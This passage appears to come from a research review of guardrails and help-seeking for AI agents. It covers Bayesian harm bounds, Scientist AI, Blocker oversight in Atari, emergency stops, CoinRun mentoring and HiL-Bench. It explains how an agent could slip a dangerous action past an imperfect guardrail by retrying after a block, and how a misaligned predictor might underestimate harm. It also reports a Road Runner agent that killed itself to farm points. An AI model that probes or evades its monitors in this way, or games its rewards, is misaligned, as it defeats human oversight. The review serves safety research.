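*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example of what can go wrong without realizability. The true coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses with any weight are a coin biased towards heads and one equally biased towards tails. The posterior never settles and keeps swinging from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other.

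*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum critique, argues that the whole approach is circular. To verify that the list contains an adequate model of the world, one would have to solve the safety problem that the bound was meant to address. It also states that the bound has no fallback if the truth is missing. That goes too far for independent data, where the closest hypotheses on the list together gain all the weight. (They are closest in predicting the observations, which doesn't make them right about harm.)

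The charge of circularity also seems too strong. Designers don't need to know which hypothesis is true, because they can use a list so broad that it almost certainly includes the truth, as Cohen and Hutter do. With such a list, however, they have no usable prior weight, and exact computation is infeasible.

### Approximating the oracle

With 100 features instead of ten, the bandit would have about 10³⁰ hypotheses. The researchers suggest training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly. But the guardrail would still have to search for a cautious hypothesis before every action, and a hypothesis that describes the whole world may be too large to handle. They hope for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong. They also leave open how to turn a specification written in ordinary language into a variable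 with a probability.

Bengio sees reason for optimism because more computing power can bring such estimates closer to the exact posterior without new data. Safety could then improve as AI systems become more powerful. However, even the exact posterior can underestimate a danger if the data contain too little evidence of it.

A learned oracle also loses the protection against an agent that searches for errors. If the oracle misses 1% of dangerous actions at random, an agent that proposes 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, uses a guardrail that lets the agent try again after a block. A prompted model labels each proposed action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, it explains why, and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. The explanation may lead the agent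 to a safe alternative, but the retry also gives the agent another chance to get a dangerous action past an imperfect check, and the guardrail doesn't bound the probability of harm.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and others have since made the guardrail part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes it as a check on other AI systems and points out a weakness in estimates for very unlikely scenarios. The probability of harm given a scenario is the probability that both occur, divided by the probability of the scenario. If the scenario has a probability of 10⁻¹² and the estimate of that joint probability has an error of the same size, the result could be anything from 0 to 1. The proposed guardrail can therefore also reject scenarios that are too improbable, and may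 block actions just because they are strange.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of each action with the risk of abstaining. Their guardrail blocks an action if it raises the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), by more than a set amount. If that amount is 1, the guardrail permits a risk of up to about 2.7% when abstaining carries a 1% risk, and up to about 2.7 in a billion when abstaining carries a risk of one in a billion. Comparing with abstention helps when waiting is dangerous. In a burning building where doing nothing has a 30% chance of disaster, a fixed threshold of 1% would block a rescue with a 10% risk, but the relative rule allows it.

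The 2026 paper mainly addresses the danger that the trained predictor itself is misaligned. Such a predictor would let harmful actions past the guardrail only if it underestimated harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare among all possible predictors, and that training won't favour them if it never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. The argument is weaker if a network's errors have a common cause, since one flaw could then lower many harm estimates at once.

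The theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The training data must also separate facts about the world from claims that people make, and the paper sets requirements for this step but gives no finished algorithm. The guarantee is relative to the posterior, not the truth. The predictor estimates a single posterior probability of harm, averaged over hypotheses, so a dangerous minority hypothesis like C can again go unnoticed.

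## Experiments with agents that ask for help

According to the theorems, an agent can stay safe with few queries if it recognises when to ask and its advisor gives reliable answers. Researchers have tested parts of this, mostly in games and simulators where a failure harms no one.

### A person who checks every action

In an early experiment, *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn three Atari games. The agent saw the screen and never asked for help. The person checked each action and replaced any that was about to cause a catastrophe, and the agent received a penalty. After 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over permanently.

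The catastrophes were easy to avoid at the last moment. In Pong, for example, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and deaths on the first level of Road Runner fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Even at this rate, the chance of at least one death in 10,000 frames is 63%.

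An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed because it didn't recognise the danger in the top right corner. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait there for the Coyote to kill it, so that it could repeat the level and collect more points. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20. The human overseers had made those mistakes in a simple game, which is relevant to the assumption that the advisor is reliable.

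The Blocker could never be safely removed, because even after an agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept varying between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, since an agent that avoids catastrophes stops getting evidence of how bad they are. The Bayesian agents in the theorems don't have this problem, which is one reason they can query less and less.

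The human time needed to train a Blocker is

seconds per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × attempted catastrophes needed.

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame and the agent attempted a catastrophe once every 166 frames, so collecting 120 examples took about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames. If it had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method wouldn't scale. They suggested calling the person only when the agent approached unfamiliar situations, but said that such a trigger must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

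The zero counts in Pong and Space Invaders don't show that the risk was tiny. If an agent completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure, its risk per run could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million such runs. None of the experiments described here measures probabilities as small as those in the theorems.

### Emergency stops

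Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa (2019), in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, used recordings of an expert to build an automatic trigger. It ends the episode, with no further reward, when the agent leaves a permitted set of states, roughly those the expert tends to visit. The agent then starts again.

The main purpose was to speed up learning. A smaller set leaves less to explore, but it may leave out states that the best policy needs. Let H be the length of an episode and h(s) the probability that the expert visits state s at least once in an episode. If ξ is the sum of h(s) over all excluded states, then

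expert's expected reward − best expected reward with the stops ≤ ξH.

To see why, suppose the expert acts with the stops in place. It enters an excluded state with probability at most ξ, and a stop reduces its reward by at most H units. The best policy with the stops does at least as well as the expert does with them. If the expert never visits an excluded state, ξ is zero and the best policy with the stops is at least as good as the expert without them.

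Over T steps there are T/H episodes, so the loss can add up to ξT. In return, the agent's regret while learning depends only on the number of permitted states. For S states and A actions, Ainsworth and colleagues cite a bound on this regret of

√(H·S·A·T) + H²·S²·A.

Suppose the expert is optimal, episodes last 100 steps, and there are 1,000 states and four actions. Excluding the 500 states that the expert visits least gives ξ = 1%. The bounds on total regret, as a share of the maximum reward, are then:

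| Steps T | Without stops | With stops |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 40% | 11% |
| 10¹² | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| 10¹³ | 0.42% | 1.1% |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.05% | 1.0% |

The stops improve the bound for about the first three trillion steps. After that, the lasting loss of up to 1% outweighs the faster learning. A designer could remove the stops later, because a policy learned with them also works without them, but the agent could then explore the excluded states.

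The designers also have to estimate h(s) from n recordings. This raises the bound on the loss to (ξ + ε)H, which holds with probability at least

1 − S·e^(−2ε²n/S²).

For 100 states, ε = 1% and 99% confidence, this requires about 460 million recordings. In practice, Ainsworth and colleagues found that as few as ten recordings could be enough in FrozenLake, a slippery grid with holes. Excluding half of its states made learning much faster and reduced final performance only slightly, and the method worked well even with mediocre experts. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, many agents without stops learned to flip over and scoot along. Over 48 repetitions, agents with stops learned faster and ended up running better.

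These results support the idea that an agent can learn a lot from a few examples given by an imperfect advisor. They provide less evidence about permanent mistakes, because the stop comes only after the agent has entered an excluded state, which would be too late if that state were a trap.

### Asking after the mistake

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent can tell for itself when to ask for help. The experiments used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

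The advisor was a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the advisor chose its action for one step. The researchers tried five triggers for asking, all based on the first agent's uncertainty, such as a low probability for its most likely action. They set each trigger's threshold from the agent's behaviour in training, which let them vary how often it asked, from 0% to 100% of steps. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

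All five triggers did better than never asking, even when requests were rare. However, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin, although that was what had changed since training.

The researchers then tried a trigger based on unfamiliarity, using an anomaly detection method called Deep SVDD. It learns to place ordinary observations close to a central point and scores new ones by their distance from it. It barely beat the uncertainty triggers when applied to the raw screen, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the screen, but only about as well as asking at random, which clearly beat all five uncertainty triggers.

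To find out how much better a trigger could be, the researchers trained two policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels themselves. This is unrealistic because a designer wouldn't normally have access to the test conditions. Both policies scored higher than the advisor alone, so an agent that asks at the right times can do better than one that always asks.

The policy given the raw screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, because running right had always been enough to reach it.

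This is a problem for the distance-based query rule in Plaut and colleagues' theorems. The rule requires distances that reflect differences in what is safe to do, and a representation learned for one task may discard those differences.

### When random asking looks good

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. The agent masters easier versions of the tasks without an advisor. In the harder test versions, a policy decides at each step whether the agent or a simulated expert acts. The decision is based on the observation, the agent's internal representation, the agent's action probabilities or some combination of them.

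No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more complex triggers in several. Policies trained on the test conditions often did much better. In a box-packing task, the best realistic method scored 0.73, against 0.83 for the weakest of these policies. In the other four robot tasks, the gap was between 21% and 40%.

The results are more encouraging for safety in LavaGap, where stepping into lava is fatal. An uncertainty trigger and an unfamiliarity trigger both performed nearly as well there as the policies trained on the test conditions. Across all 19 environments, uncertainty triggers did better than Deep SVDD in ten. This comparison may be unreliable, because the paper's appendix describes the agent asking for help when the Deep SVDD anomaly score is low, while the main text describes the opposite, though this may only be a mistake in the description.

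The score combines reward with a penalty for asking for help, so it doesn't show how many requests the agent made or how many failures remained. The penalty for each request is a share α of the expert's average reward per step, and Danesh and colleagues combine the results for different values of α up to 1. If the results were averaged evenly over all α from 0 to 1, an agent that always asks would score about half of the expert's reward. An agent that never asks and gets 60% of the expert's reward would score higher, even if fatal accidents caused the entire 40% loss.

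Random asking is also much less useful when a single step can be fatal. An agent that asks at random on 30% of steps has a 70% chance of getting no help on the fatal step. Missing help on one step matters less in CoinRun, because help on any of several steps may steer the agent to the coin.

The agents in these two studies don't learn from the expert's answers, so neither study tests whether an agent can ask for help less often over time without adding risk.

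The timing of requests is also a problem in driving simulations. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), an uncertainty trigger missed a safety violation and requested help at another point when the agent was driving correctly. The paper proposes a trigger that adapts as the agent learns.

### Coding agents that guess

Language models can ask questions in words, but they often fail to notice when they should. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time on the 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Each task had three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, and the agent had to resolve all of them to pass.

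The agent could ask questions at any time. Another language model played the human advisor, and answered only if the question addressed one of the gaps. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Model and task | Passed with all information given | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
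| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

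The first column of results shows how an agent would perform if it asked every necessary question. Agents that couldn't ask passed at most 5% of the time, because the researchers chose tasks that were nearly impossible without help. We can estimate from the last two columns that Claude asked about four questions per database task and GPT-5.3-Codex about one.

An agent had to resolve every gap in a task to succeed. Tasks had 3.8 gaps on average, so an agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each one would resolve them all in about 15% of attempts. It would succeed in at least one of three attempts about 40% of the time, close to Claude's actual result. If mistakes were permanent, the agent would get only one attempt, so its chance of success would be about 15%.

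The agent also can't ask all its questions in advance, because many gaps appear only once it starts work. When Claude saw only the description of a database task, it resolved 11% of the gaps instead of 61%. A model with 32 billion parameters learned to ask better questions, and its pass rate rose, after reinforcement learning that rewarded relevant questions and resolved gaps. The improvement carried over between the two kinds of task.

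An agent can also stop without asking anyone. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) told agents based on 12 language models to quit when they weren't confident. On a scale from 0 to 3, the agents' average safety score rose by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Quitting makes an agent safer only when stopping is itself safe. The average score also doesn't show how often the worst failures still occurred.

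### Human advisors

The advisors in CoinRun, the 19-environment comparison and HiL-Bench were all programs, so they didn't get tired or distracted, and taking over in the middle of a task didn't confuse them as it might a person. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts may not capture human variability and biases, and that requests may burden a real expert more at some times than at others.

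In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that could ask human operators for help during live missions. The robot learned from records of its own progress and of how much past interventions had helped, and it asked when it predicted that help would improve the outcome. This reduced unnecessary alerts, made exploration more efficient, and gave novice operators better support without making experts perform worse. Because the robot takes into account whether the operator is likely to help, it can avoid some useless requests, but it then has to handle those situations alone.
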